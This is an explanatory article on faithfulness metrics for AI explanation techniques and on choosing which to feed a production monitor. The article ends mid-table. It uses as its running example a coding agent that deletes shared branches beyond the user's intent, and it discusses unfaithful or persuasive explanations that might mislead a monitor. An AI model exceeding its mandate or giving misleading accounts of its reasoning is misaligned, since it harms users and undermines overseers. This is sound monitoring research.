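# Comparing explanation techniques by average faithfulness, and choosing which to prioritise in production monitoring

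## Explanation techniques, faithfulness and production monitoring

An explanation technique is a procedure that gives an account of why an AI model produced an output. Faithfulness is how accurately that account reflects what the model did to reach the output. Researchers have devised many metrics that score faithfulness, mostly to compare techniques in the laboratory. Companies that run models for customers want to know when a model does something it should not, and an account of why it acted might help them notice. A team choosing a technique for this purpose can easily end up averaging each technique's published scores and adopting the one with the highest average.

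Suppose a team runs a coding assistant, a model that edits files and runs commands for users. A user asks it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a software project. The assistant lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case like this, adapted from the AI company's own incident log. The team wants an alert when its assistant oversteps in this way, but people cannot read everything the assistant does. OpenAI calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code. So the team builds a monitor, a system that examines live use of the model and raises an alert when it detects a target behaviour. The team must then decide what the monitor reads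 for each request. The four candidates are shown here with invented contents for the branch request.

| What the monitor reads | Kind of technique | What it might contain | Access the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input importance map | Feature attribution | A score for every word of the prompt, highest on "clean up" and "old" | Inputs and outputs; for some methods, the model's internals |
| Self-explanation | Written explanation | A note, written afterwards, that the branches had been idle for months | Text |
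| Chain of thought | Written explanation | Working notes from before the command, perhaps with a doubt about the shared server | Text, if the provider releases it |
| Probe score | Activation reader | A single number, say 0.83 | Activations |

The team could also give the monitor no explanation at all, so an explanation is worth including only if the monitor does better with it. Anthropic gives no explanation to its monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic's engineers added the agent's own messages and the results of its commands, the monitor did worse on their test set of oversteps.

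### Three kinds of technique

Feature attributions divide credit for an output among the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the result as a list of numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, one for each of the d parts. Many methods aim for numbers that add up to f(x) − f(x′), where f(x) is the model's score for its output on the real input and f(x′) is its score on a reference input, such as a blank one. The crudest method removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls, which requires only the ability to query the model and see its scores. Other methods trace the effect of each word through the model's internals. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that the computation required limits these methods on the largest language models. For example, removing words one at a time from a 5,000-word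 prompt takes 5,000 extra runs for one explanation.

Written explanations are text that the model itself produces. A self-explanation is the model's account of why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before the answer. Much of their appeal is that they are in plain language and need no special equipment. However, a provider may release a summary in place of the raw reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the two and point out that a summary can drop the hedging and backtracking a monitor would need. A team that rents its model from another company may see only the summary.

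Activation readers work from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on activations from labelled examples. A basic probe averages the activations over the whole text into one list of numbers x̄, multiplies it by a learned list of weights w, and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, σ(w·x̄ + b). Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that its best probes for requests to help with cyberattacks performed about as well as a prompted classifier (a language model instructed to judge whether a text shows the target behaviour) at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

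A probe score explains very little, though. It indicates that the assistant's internal state resembles the states in the positively labelled examples, but not why. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, give more detail. Both methods require access to the activations, so the team must run the model on its own machines or be the company that made it.

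### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Correctness is a property of the model's answer. People often confuse faithfulness, plausibility and correctness, but a small coding error shows how much they can differ.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than its first argument, then adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs.

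Suppose the model explains its wrong answer in one of two ways. It writes either that it took the range from the names "max" and "min", or that it worked through the arithmetic, multiplying by 10, rounding down and adding 2. The second explanation sounds more competent, and a reader in a hurry would accept it. But it is unfaithful, because the model's answer changed when the names changed, which would not have happened if the model had followed the arithmetic. The first explanation fits the experiment, so it is faithful even though the answer is wrong. A model can just as easily give a right answer and a false account of how it got there.

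Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Language models can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models a security analysis to check, along with the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. According to the analysis, stray null characters (the markers that end a piece of text) would make a program underestimate the space it needed and overflow its memory. All three jurors accepted this. Two human reviews rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same marker, so both treat the text as having the same length. These verdicts do not settle whether the reasoning was faithful, since the model that wrote the analysis may well have reached its conclusion through the bad argument it gave.

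For the coding assistant, the ideal explanation is a faithful account of a bad action, such as a line in its chain of thought acknowledging that the user probably meant only local branches. A polished excuse is worse than no explanation because it might persuade the monitor to approve the command. Anthropic gives this as its reason for hiding the agent's prose from the monitor.

### Why there is no answer key

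Engineers with full access can record every number the assistant computes to produce a command, but they have no agreed way to translate those numbers into reasons that they could check an explanation against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly describes the existing tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that no gold metric exists.

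In many of the tests, the tester works out what the explanation implies about how the model would behave if something were different, makes that change, and checks how the model responds. Renaming the parameters of randomNum was a test of this type. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, whoever designs such a test has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a response in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. For example, one test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and looks for a large fall in the model's confidence, while another keeps only those words and looks for a small fall. Both seem like reasonable measures of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite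 orders.

Researchers can get closer to knowing what caused a model's answer by planting the cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor favours option B, and then check whether removing it changes the answer. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. However, planted causes are tidier than real ones. Karvonen and colleagues point to a method by Hase and Potts for training more faithful reasoning, which gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

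*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models predict other models' behaviour better when given those models' self-explanations. The explanations helped for every model in the study, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations unconnected to how a model decides would be unlikely to do that, so the result is indirect evidence of faithfulness. But it measures usefulness for prediction on one set of tasks, and scores from other tests may not agree with it.

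### From request to alert to review

A production monitor turns its input into a decision. In Kramár and colleagues' system, a probe scores each incoming prompt, and a score above a set threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal reply. They also tried using two thresholds, where prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and the uncertain ones in between go to a prompted classifier. Sending about 8% of cases to the classifier gave a lower error than either the probe or the classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

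Monitoring systems respond to alerts in different ways. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes that crossing the threshold may stop the run, escalate the request or bring in a person. Anthropic's monitor blocks the command and lets the agent look for a safer route, but a human takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) tracks the whole of a long task and can pause it. The user then inspects the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

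Human review is less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the company's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the testers had no project of their own at stake, but the gap is very large. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also observes that nobody inspects the whole system in a large codebase, so reviewers lack the evidence they need unless the surrounding system records it. An explanation could therefore help a reviewer even if it gives the monitor no additional information.

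Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of true cases that it catches:

recall = true cases caught ÷ all true cases

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alert:

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

In Anthropic's tests, its monitor missed 17% of 52 real oversteps and had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real commands from its own staff. The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate because it is based on only 52 cases, which give a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

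Most alerts can be false even when the false positive rate is low, because harmless commands are so common. If 10 commands in 10,000 were real oversteps, a monitor with these rates would catch about 8 of them and flag about 40 harmless commands, so one alert in six would be genuine. The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long task. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% per task after ten independent checks, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. At 0.4% per command, a session of 100 checked commands has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. That is tolerable if a false alarm makes the agent retry once, but much less so if it wakes an engineer.

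A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. The first, fast stage of Anthropic's monitor missed 6.6% of the oversteps, with a false positive rate of 8.5%. The second stage reduced the false positive rate to 0.4% but let more oversteps through. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

Measuring all this takes labelled cases and reviewers' time, whereas average faithfulness scores are already available in the literature. The team needs to work out what it can learn from a technique's average score, given that every score in the average rests on an indirect test, and on what basis to choose the technique its monitor uses.

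## Scoring feature attributions

To score a feature attribution, testers usually remove parts of the input and run the model again. For example, we can divide the branch request into three parts, "clean up", "old" and "branches", and let s be the probability that the assistant issues the command to delete branches from the shared server. The scores below are invented.

| Words the model sees | s |
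|---|---|
| clean up old branches | 0.9 |
| clean up old | 0.6 |
| clean up | 0.4 |
| old branches | 0.3 |
| branches | 0.2 |
| nothing | 0.1 |

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the full input and R the set of words that an explanation marks as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is the fall when the tester removes everything else:

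sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the explanation marks "clean up" and "old", its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

An explanation that marks the whole prompt does better on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0, although the reader learns nothing from it. Testers therefore have to limit how many words an explanation may mark, and the scores depend on the limit they choose.

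### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion avoid a single limit by working through the whole ranking. For deletion, the tester removes the most important feature, then the next, and records the score at each step. For insertion, the tester starts from a blank input and adds the features back in the same order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define each metric as a sum over the steps:

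deletion = Σᵢ s(x without the top i features)

insertion = Σᵢ s(the top i features alone)

A faithful ranking should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score. With the order "clean up", "old", "branches", the deletion score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the insertion score is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.9. The reverse order gives a deletion score of 1.1 and an insertion score of 1.4, both of which are worse.

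The scores depend only on the order of the attributions. Attributions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 get the same scores as 0.78, 0.01 and 0.005, even though the second set gives nearly all the credit to "clean up".

### Infidelity

Infidelity takes the sizes into account. It is the expected squared gap between the fall in the score that the attributions imply and the fall that actually occurs. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, adapted to the notation here, it is

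infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of attributions. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then Iᵀφ is just the sum of the attributions of the removed words.

In this example, the attributions are 0.5 for "clean up", 0.2 for "old" and 0.1 for "branches". Removing "clean up" should lower the score by 0.5 but lowers it by 0.6, so the squared gap is 0.01. Removing "branches" should lower it by 0.1 but lowers it by 0.3, so the squared gap is 0.04. Removing "clean up" and "old" together should lower it by 0.7 and does, so the squared gap is 0. If the three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is the average of these squared gaps, 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017.

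The score depends on which removals the tester chooses. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers use the name "infidelity" both when they add Gaussian noise to the input, which tests robustness to noise, and when they remove a few features at a time, which tests feature removal.

### When two words do the same job

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two words is present and 0 otherwise. A prompt contains both words, and an explanation marks only word 1. Keeping only word 1 leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Removing word 1 also leaves the output at 1, because word 2 is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score.

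Now suppose the model needs both words. It outputs 0 whether we keep only word 1 or remove it. The same explanation then scores 1 on both metrics, which is the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

| Score for the explanation "word 1" | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0, the best | 1, the worst |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0, the worst | 1, the best |
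| Infidelity (lower is better) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The explanation has the same fault in both models, because it leaves out a word that matters as much as the one it names. Comprehensiveness detects the omission only when either word alone is enough for the prediction, and sufficiency detects it only when the model needs both. A tester who ran only one metric would approve the explanation for one model and reject it for the other.

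The infidelity row gives equal weight to removing word 1, word 2 and both. An explanation that splits the credit equally scores 1/6 in either model, half the infidelity of "word 1", which seems right. But no pair of attributions scores below 1/9, because attributions are added to predict the effect of removing both words, and in neither model is that effect the sum of the effects of removing each word alone. The choice of removals can also make an absurd explanation score best. If the tester only removes one word at a time, the output of the either-word model never changes, so an explanation that gives both words zero importance achieves a perfect infidelity of 0.

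An attribution method that removes one word at a time would produce that explanation. This could easily happen with the coding assistant if a user wrote "clean up the old branches, just get rid of them", because either phrase alone might be enough to trigger the command.

Faithfulness metrics also disagree outside toy models. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found this when comparing current metrics on tabular data classification. The disagreement leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation.

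### What replaces a removed feature

A model that expects an image of a certain size cannot accept one with missing pixels, so the tester has to replace each removed pixel with something else, such as black, grey or random noise. Researchers call this replacement the baseline. Words can actually be deleted from text, but the result can be odd. Deleting one word from "clean up old branches" can leave a normal request, "clean up branches", or a fragment that few users would send, "clean up old". If the score falls, the cause may be the missing word or the odd phrasing that remains.

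Picard and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images and baselines that included flat colours, noise, shuffled patches and local averages. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed substantially with the baseline, so anyone who wanted a particular method to rank first could choose a baseline that favoured it.

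The same thing happens in a simple linear model. Let the score be s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with inputs x = (4, 1) and weights w = (1, 2), so that s = 6. Saliency ranks features by how sensitive the score is to them, which here depends only on the weights, so it puts feature 2 first. Occlusion ranks features by how far the score falls when each is replaced with a blank value, here zero. The score falls by 4 for feature 1 and by 2 for feature 2, so occlusion puts feature 1 first.

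| Baseline | Deletion score, occlusion's order | Deletion score, saliency's order | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Occlusion |
| Lower the feature by 0.5 | 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 | Saliency |

Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. With a zero baseline, the best order depends on each weight multiplied by its input, which is how occlusion and integrated gradients rank features. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the real input. With added noise, they conclude that saliency is optimal, but their proof has a sign error. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to a positively weighted feature raises the model's output, so reversing saliency's order gives the lowest deletion score. The best order still depends only on the weights, and their main point holds that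 the baseline can determine which method scores best, even in a linear model.

Insertion rankings on the same classifier hardly moved when the baseline changed, but insertion starts from an unrealistic image made entirely of baseline. Picard and colleagues used the model's internal representations to measure how far each partly filled image was from its nearest neighbour in the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the range the model had trained on. Insertion therefore mostly measures how quickly a ranking makes the image recognisable to the model, so the stability of its rankings is not very useful. Deletion gets most of its score from nearly normal images, so it could be reliable with a good baseline.

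A good baseline is hard to find because those that erased more information also produced stranger images. Blank-looking images were not neutral, as the classifier confidently assigned a class to most of them. Realistic filler can put back the information it was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A tool that fills the gap convincingly would replace the snow with more snow. Similarly, a language model asked to fill the gap in "clean up ___ branches" might well put "stale" back. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each model, an image that brings its last internal layer close to zero. This reduced the trade-off between erasing information and keeping images realistic, but did not remove it.

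Another remedy is to retrain the model. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers remove the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new model on what is left and check whether its accuracy falls further than after random removal. The new model was trained on altered inputs, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall. But each point on the curve requires a full training run, which rules the test out for a large language model. The test also measures how well a new model can do without those features, whereas a monitoring team wants to know how its deployed model used them.

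In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs less computation. They replaced a random 10% to 80% of the features with each candidate baseline and kept the baseline that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra loss of performance probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. For text in the model they show, this favoured the mask token, a placeholder used in training such models. But a baseline can also have little effect on performance because it leaves the information in, as the snow does. Picard and colleagues' results suggest that baselines with little effect often do this.

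### A large comparison

Saifullah and colleagues fixed their baselines, then compared 13 attribution methods on models that process documents such as forms, receipts and letters. They used eight datasets, four models and 17 metrics, nine of which measure faithfulness. For each metric, they ranked the methods separately on every combination of dataset and model, then averaged the ranks.

Occlusion, which here used a window that slides across the text and the page image, ranked first on faithfulness. Raw attention, which measures importance by the weights the model uses to combine parts of its input, came second, followed by feature ablation, which replaces one word or image patch at a time, and integrated gradients. Many differences between methods were not statistically significant, and the study recommends testing on several datasets and models before preferring one method to another.

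The comparison favoured occlusion because the metrics used the same baselines as the methods. Most of the faithfulness metrics tested occlusion's attributions by making much the same replacements that occlusion had used to compute them. Its win is good evidence that it captures the effect of those replacements. It is unclear whether it would also win with other baselines, and Picard and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it.

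The methods near the top also disagreed about which inputs the same model was using. On scanned pages from the tobacco industry, raw attention placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while integrated gradients placed most of the importance in the text. A team's conclusions about the model would therefore depend heavily on which of these high-ranked methods it chose.

Five of the nine metrics ranked the methods in much the same way. These were sufficiency, two metrics based on removing features in ranked order, and two that correlate attributions with falls in the score. A sixth agreed moderately with these five, and a seventh agreed only weakly with one of them. The last two, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with any of the others, and Saifullah and colleagues judged both unreliable.

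Monotonicity gives a 1 if the score moves in a single direction at every step and a 0 otherwise. One small reversal is enough for a 0, so nearly every method got 0 nearly every time. Infidelity gave almost identical values to 11 of the 13 methods. The version tested adds noise to the input, so this result is not evidence against versions that remove whole words.

All four models are transformers that classify or label documents. The study is a good guide to how such comparisons behave, but it is weak evidence about which method would suit a coding assistant, because none of the models writes text or runs commands.

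### Controls with no information

An importance map made of random numbers contains no information about the model, so a sound faithfulness metric should rank it near the bottom. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert et al.) tests 14 metrics this way. It scores nine real attribution methods alongside three dummies: random noise, an edge detector that ignores the model, and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. The comparison covers 2,000 images from each of two datasets, with two classifiers for one dataset and one for the other.

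None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummy maps low in every setting. Two of them, which remove important pixels or patches and track the classifier's score, ranked random maps highly on one type of classifier. Monotonicity ranked the central-blob dummy best on one dataset and worst on another, even after Stassin and colleagues had replaced the metric's all-or-nothing result with a percentage.

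Random pixels may do well because black dots scattered over an image disrupt a classifier wherever they land. Whatever the cause, a method that scores well on such a metric may reveal nothing about the model. Saifullah and colleagues' comparison included no dummy methods, so it doesn't show how far above chance the winner scored.

The control would be easy to run for the coding assistant. The team could score several hundred random rankings of the words in each prompt and record the spread of scores. Even a high score for a technique is not evidence that its rankings are better than chance if the score falls inside that spread.

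### Models with known attributions

Random controls can expose metrics that reward noise, but they cannot show that the winning method is right. To check that, testers need models whose workings they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network follows a known rule. Two of the networks are versions of the either-word and both-words models, with ten inputs instead of two. In another, some inputs cancel the effect of others.

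They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A faithful method should assign its credit to the trigger. The table gives errors for the hand-built networks (0 is perfect) and the share of credit assigned to the trigger word for the language model (1 is perfect).

| Method | Error, either input is enough | Error, all inputs needed | Error, inputs that cancel | Share of credit on trigger word |
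|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.040 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.669 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.470 | 0.135 |
| Feature ablation | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.000 |

Shapley value sampling averages a feature's effect over many random orders of adding features, and KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity by fitting a linear model. Integrated gradients scored perfectly on the two logical rules but came last on the language model. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because its path from a blank to a word passes through points that don't correspond to any word. A team that chose integrated gradients for its results on small networks would have chosen poorly for text.

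Feature ablation's perfect score should also be interpreted cautiously. A single word decides the outcome in this test, which is the ideal case for a method that removes one word at a time. If the prompt contained two trigger words and either was sufficient, the method would assign no credit to either. The perfect score also came from a version of the model that responded to the trigger very reliably but had lost more of its general ability. In a version closer to an ordinary assistant, no method assigned more than about 8% of the credit to the trigger on average.

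Even known attributions can depend on a conventional choice of baseline. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. A protocol by Bastings and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey describe, is closer to ordinary use. Researchers plant shortcut words in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them and then check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top.

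The hand-built networks were good at exposing faulty software. DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a baseline back through the network, had an average error of 62.9 on one test where the error should have been close to 0. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to 0. A team relying on a published average for DeepLIFT would not have learned that its own copy was broken.

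### Rank correlations between metrics

A team that runs several metrics should check how far they rank techniques in the same order. Stassin and colleagues used Kendall's τ for this. It compares every pair of methods and counts the p pairs that two metrics put in the same order and the q pairs that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (p − q) ÷ (p + q)

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Stassin and colleagues compared 12 methods, including the dummies, which makes 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that the two metrics order about three pairs differently.

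No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all of the settings tested. The two that agreed most both correlate attributions with drops in the score, and on one dataset they had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 for the two classifiers. Changing the baseline could also change the correlation between two metrics. For example, the τ between monotonicity and a pixel-removal metric was −0.67 when the replacement pixels were white and −0.01 when their values were drawn from the image's range.

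Saifullah and colleagues found much stronger agreement using a similar rank correlation on documents. The data, models and baselines all differed, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the stronger agreement. A team cannot assume that two metrics will agree on its own model just because they agreed in someone else's study.

High agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that agreement can increase confidence in the metrics' results, but most of the metrics that agreed in their study remove features and insert the same baseline, so they would tend to share any error the baseline causes. In Stassin and colleagues' study, one of the metrics that gave random maps a good rank was also the most consistent across baselines, with correlations above 0.85. If two metrics remove words in the same way and nearly always agree,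 the team learns little more from using both than from using one.

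## Scoring chains of thought and self-explanations

Testers can score some self-explanations the same way they score feature attributions. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two older open-weight models label short texts as positive or negative and name the one word that mattered most. When they blanked out that word and asked for the label again, it changed only 12% to 14% of the time.

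That result is less bad than it looks, because a single word rarely decides a label. Doi and colleagues also blanked out each word in turn to find the most influential one, and removing it changed the label in only 30% to 34% of cases. The remaining words were usually enough to keep the label the same, as in the either-word model. A model that always named the right word would therefore score only about a third on this test.

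Most written explanations give reasons in sentences and do not single out words. Testers use three other families of test for them.

| Test | What the tester does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Adds a cue that changes the answer | The text acknowledges the cue |
| Reasoning intervention | Cuts or corrupts the chain of thought | The answer changes too |
| Prediction test | Shows the explanation to an observer | The observer predicts the model better |

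### Hint tests

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

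The score is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = kept cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ all kept cases

Five hints added text that presented the wrong option as a Stanford professor's belief, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, the entry in a fake answer key, the answer an automated grader expected, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access. A sixth hint only reordered the options, so there was no added text for the model to acknowledge.

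Step 3 removes hints that had no effect, but it also keeps some cases where the model switched to the hinted answer by chance. Any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer, and if the model picked one of the other three options at random, a third of its changes would match the hint.

For the coding assistant, the team could plant a line in the project's notes saying that the lead engineer wants the server copies of the branches deleted too. It would keep the runs in which the assistant switched from deleting local branches to deleting shared ones, then check whether the chain of thought mentions what the engineer wanted.

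The result depends on whether the team can read the models' reasoning or only their final answers. Young searched both for hint-related keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such a keyword, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but a team that sees only final answers would miss most acknowledgements of the hints.

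### Three classifiers, three scores

Step 4 requires a judgement about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this judgement matters by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from the 12 models. The first looks for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested. The second starts with the same patterns and sends any text without a match to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The third is a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

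The pattern classifier labelled 74.4% of the cases faithful, the two-stage classifier 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The gap between the two-stage classifier and Sonnet varied greatly by type of hint.

| Hint | Cases | Two-stage | Sonnet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 |
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 |
| Fake answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 |
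| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 |

The pattern classifier's rates by hint type average about 82%, which contradicts its overall 74.4%, so the table omits them.

The overall gap of 13 points understates how often the two-stage classifier and Sonnet disagreed. They gave opposite verdicts on 2,768 cases (27%), but some of these differences cancelled out in the totals. Almost none cancelled out on the sycophancy hints, where only the two-stage classifier judged the text faithful in 883 cases and only Sonnet did in 2.

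Cohen's κ measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On the sycophancy hints, the two classifiers agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. If they had assigned the label "faithful" at random, at their respective rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, they would have agreed on 53.7%. This gives a κ of (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest κ for any hint type was only 0.42.

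Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then says that after careful analysis of the chemistry it also arrives at B. The pattern classifier accepts this text because it mentions the hint. Sonnet was instructed to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and it rejects the text because the professor's view is presented as incidental. The three models in the two-stage classifier had the same instructions as Sonnet, but this text never reached them because the pattern match had already accepted it. The looser standard therefore comes from the first stage.

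Young considers both standards defensible. Sonnet's seems closer to measuring faithfulness as a whole. These cases are in the dataset only because the model changed its answer when the hint was added, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A mention of the hint could still be useful to a monitor, since it shows that the professor's opinion was available to influence the model.

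The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the two-stage classifier, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported a faithfulness rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young obtained 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the two-stage classifier. Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies, so the choice of classifier does not explain the whole difference. Young recommends running at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This is inexpensive, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 cases for $48.99. Because the study has no human labels, it cannot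 show which classifier was more accurate.

### What an omitted hint means

A hint test can show that an explanation left out a known cause, but researchers disagree about how much this counts against the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that anyone who relies on one should verify it first. Barez, Wu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, still support using chains of thought for monitoring.

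*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves far more than a short text can hold, so every chain of thought leaves something out. In some models, more than half of the chains that the hint test flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful on other metrics. With more computation per question, the share of chains that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

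Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can act through the chain of thought without appearing in it. In the branch example, the planted note might lead the assistant to list shared branches to delete, and that list might then lead to the command. The chain would fail the hint test because it never mentions the engineer, yet it would show what the assistant was about to do. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint does not prove a chain unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

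Hint tests also work less well as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests need models that hints can sway, and better models are harder to sway. If a hint changes the answer in 2% of 1,000 runs, the tester has only 20 cases to score, and a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%.

### Interventions on the reasoning

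A model can acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought and still reach its answer without using the chain. Testers change the chain to find out whether the answer depends on it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests, which Lanham and colleagues developed.

| Intervention | Change to the chain of thought | Result expected of a faithful chain |
|---|---|---|
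| Early answering | Remove some or all of it | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace it with meaningless characters | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error | The answer changes |
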